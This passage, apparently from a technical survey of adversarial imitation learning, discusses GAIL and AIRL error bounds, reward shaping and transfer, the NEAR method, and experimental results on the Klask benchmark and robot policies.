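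A richer class of discriminators can represent more rewards, but it also overfits more easily. The full bound adds terms for this estimation error. One is 12Δ√(log(2/δ)/m), where the scores lie between −Δ and Δ, m is the number of state-action pairs, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Four demonstrations in the original GAIL experiments together contain about 200 pairs. With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the term is then 1.63, which becomes 163 after division by 1 − γ = 0.01. The largest possible gap for a reward between −1 and 1 is 200. Even with 10,000 pairs, the term would still be 23 after the division. So the theorem identifies what a guarantee depends on, but it can't explain why GAIL did so well with four demonstrations.

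A gradient penalty shrinks the discriminator class, so a moderate weight should work best. When Xu and colleagues tested GAIL on simulated robots, penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 did better than 0 or 10. In the SAM experiments, however, returns kept rising up to a weight of 10, so the best weight isn't the same in every setup.

Both bounds in this section grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the task, while the corresponding bound for cloning grows with the square of that length. Xu and colleagues assume in their comparison that training optimises the adversarial objective well, and they don't conclude that GAIL is better overall.

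### Smooth rewards away from the data

In the steering example, the expert steers at 0 degrees and the learner at 2. A 1-Lipschitz critic that scores these angles 0 and −2 can give −5 degrees any score from −5 to 5 without changing its loss. More generally, if the true and learned rewards are both 1-Lipschitz and agree on all the data, they can still differ by up to 2d at a distance d from the data, so the possible error keeps growing with distance. Even this bound is uncertain with a gradient penalty, which, as Blondé and colleagues acknowledge, imposes the slope limit only locally.

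*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that must follow an expert through an L-shaped maze. The discriminator's reward had abrupt steps and changed during training as the policy moved. Where neither the expert nor the policy has been, the discriminator's output is arbitrary and can steer the policy in the wrong direction.

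Their alternative, NEAR, learns the reward from the expert's data alone, before the policy starts training. It adds noise of several sizes to the expert's state transitions and trains a network to point from the noisy copies back to the originals. The network thereby learns an energy function, which scores how close a transition is to the expert's. The agent is first rewarded with the score for the largest noise, which gives it some guidance even when its behavior is far from the expert's. Once the agent's average score has risen enough, NEAR switches to a smaller noise level with a stricter reward, and it switches back if the score falls.

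A fixed reward usually causes problems, as it did for the language-model students trained against frozen discriminators. NEAR is less vulnerable because its training data surround the expert data in every direction, instead of coming from one early policy. Its reward is still reliable only as far from the expert data as the largest noise reaches. On humanoid walking and martial arts, NEAR performed comparably to Adversarial Motion Priors, so a smoother and steadier reward didn't clearly improve the imitation.

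Fanconi and colleagues warn that if a co-trained discriminator learns too slowly, its reward is noisy and open to reward hacking, in which the policy scores well by exploiting the discriminator's errors.

### Recovering a reward that can be reused

GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward for training another robot. At the ideal equilibrium it outputs ½ for every state-action pair, so every step earns a reward of 0.69, and a new agent would learn only to make episodes longer.

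A Wasserstein critic has a different version of the problem. When the learner's distribution equals the expert's, every function has the same average under both, so every critic is optimal. A zero-centred penalty then selects a flat critic, and a one-centred penalty favours a slope of 1 in some arbitrary direction. Xiao and colleagues describe the critic as a valid reward function, in contrast to GAIL's discriminator. That is fair while the policy is still learning, but at convergence the objective no longer determines the critic.

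Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed AIRL to avoid this. They built the policy's own action probability into the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

Only f is learned. At equilibrium D is still ½ everywhere, but this now requires exp(f) to equal the expert's action probability. If the expert chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10%, f is −0.11 for the first and −2.30 for the second, so the expert's preference can be read from f but not from D.

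This f still isn't the reward. It measures how good each action is in the training environment, given everything that follows from it there. The underlying difficulty is that many rewards produce the same behaviour. For any function Φ of the state, the reward

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state, has the same optimal policy as r. Along any route the added terms cancel, except for −Φ at the start, which is the same for every route. Demonstrations alone therefore can't distinguish these rewards.

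The difference matters when the environment changes. Suppose going left in a maze leads from a state with Φ = 0 to one with Φ = 10. With a true reward of 0 and γ = 0.99, the altered reward for going left is 9.9. In the original maze, lower rewards later in the route offset this gain. If someone then blocks the passage, and the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, the agent can push against the wall and collect 9.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 990 if it continues forever.

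AIRL's remedy is to split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). Here g depends only on the state, and h is meant to absorb the unwanted terms. After training, the user keeps g and discards h. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, which rules out a cost for using energy.
- The environment is deterministic.
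- Its states are linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one step, and chains of such links must connect them all.
- The expert is optimal, in a sense that allows for some randomness in its actions.
- Training reaches its optimum.

The leftover constant is harmless only if episodes have a fixed length or the reward also covers absorbing states.

In their 2017 experiments, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged robot, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130 with the damaged robot, while one trained on the true reward scored 316. The policy that GAIL had learned on the undamaged robot scored −59 on the damaged one. AIRL's reward thus transferred only partly. Restricting it to states also lowered performance on the unmodified HalfCheetah, where AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward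 and 1,840 without the restriction.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) questioned the conditions with a three-state example. From the middle state, the agent moves to either end or stays put, each with probability ⅓, and it can never leave an end. All three states are linked, but if chance alone decides where the agent goes, we can't tell from its behaviour which end it prefers.

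They proposed a different condition, rank(P − I) = n − 1, where P contains the probabilities of moving between the n states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. They concede that nobody can test it when the dynamics are unknown. It isn't sufficient either. If an agent alternates between two states whatever it does, P − I has rank 1, as required, but every reward fits the agent's behaviour because it has no choice. The proof fails because it averages over the expert's actions, which removes the comparison between actions that reveals a preference.

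Zhang and colleagues also found that better imitation can come with a worse reward. When they replaced AIRL's reinforcement learning algorithm with soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for randomness, the policy imitated the expert much better, but the recovered reward transferred poorly. They attribute the poor transfer to the bonus, which ties the reward to the policy that was best in the original environment.

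Observing experts in more than one environment is more promising. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward can transfer to any dynamics if at least two experts share it and act under sufficiently different dynamics. With a single expert, its guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics. The paper also shows that conditions derived for a fully known expert policy don't guarantee transfer when only demonstrations are available.

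### Faults in the demonstrations

The return-gap bound limits how much better than the expert the learner can do, as well as how much worse. If the expert earns 70 out of 100 and the bound is 1, the learner earns between 69 and 71. The discriminator contributes to this limit by penalising any departure from the demonstrations, including an improvement.

Even a method designed to recover the expert's reward can recover the wrong one. AIRL's proof assumes that the expert is optimal, so if the expert always aims slightly to the left of a target, AIRL may infer that the expert intended to hit that spot.

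*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) gives an example of an imperfect expert. It introduces a benchmark based on Klask, a table-top game in which each player uses a magnet under the board to steer a peg and knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The artificial expert, trained by self-play, wins only 10% of its games against a recreational human player. When attacking, it misses its targets by 0.5 to 1.5 cm, and a policy that imitated it perfectly would reproduce those misses.

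### Stable training and poor play

GAIL didn't get that far on Klask, although its training looked healthy. Sohm and colleagues trained it for about 5 million steps and froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's behaviour exceeded 75%. The discriminator's loss settled near 0.68 and its accuracy at 55% to 60%. A discriminator that always outputs ½ has an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so these figures are about what we'd expect near equilibrium.

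The agent played poorly. It drifted passively towards the centre of the board, and 20% of its episodes ended with a peg in a goal, compared with 16% for a cloned policy. A peg in a goal counts against the player. Sohm and colleagues also cite a ratio of only 1.14 goals scored to goals conceded, but this came from self-play, where the ratio should be close to 1 at any level of skill. Against the cloned policy, the ratio was 1.36, so GAIL was not worse than cloning in every respect. Each result comes from a single trained policy.

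Sohm and colleagues took recorded expert moves, changed only the distance between the peg and the ball, and scored them again with the discriminator. The score fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned the experts' tendency to stay near the ball. This was sensible, since the expert's own training had included a reward for staying close.

But the effect was tiny. The logit varied only between 0.00 and 0.09, which corresponds to D between 0.50 and 0.52. GAIL's usual reward would rise from 0.69 to 0.74. A small range doesn't prevent learning by itself, but errors in the value network can easily outweigh the differences, as they can with saturated rewards. Staying near the ball is also only part of playing well.

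The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second along either axis, while GAIL's agent had a limit of 1.0 and was at that limit on 99.65% of its steps. Sohm and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone, though they don't claim to have found the cause of the poor play or a general limit of GAIL. Their explanation doesn't fit well with the discriminator's accuracy of 55% to 60%, because a simple threshold on speed would have classified almost every example correctly. The discriminator seems to have missed the most obvious difference in the data, perhaps because the freezing rule limited its training.

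A hand-written critic shows a mismatch between the expert and the learner that the stable loss of 0.68 did not show. The critic scores each command as minus its speed along the faster axis, which is a 1-Lipschitz function. The expert's average score is at least −0.2 and the learner's is about −1.0, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 0.8 when speed is in metres per second. With L = 1 and γ = 0.99, which was also the discount in this experiment, the return-gap bound is at least 80.

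Making a discriminator's outputs less extreme doesn't necessarily help either. *TAD* (2026) tested robot policies that act on camera images and verbal instructions. One version combined AIRL's logit reward with weight decay, replay and a simpler input for the discriminator. The discriminator's outputs became less saturated and its accuracy was about 78%, but the robot succeeded in only 26.2% of trials, close to the level of supervised fine-tuning alone. Because this version made all four changes at once, the result doesn't show whether any of them would help on its own.

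*TAD* also includes a control in which the reward was random noise, and success during training still peaked at 42%. That figure isn't comparable with the 26.2%, because it was measured during training with randomly sampled actions, not in a separate test. But it shows that a policy can briefly look successful when its reward contains no information about the expert.
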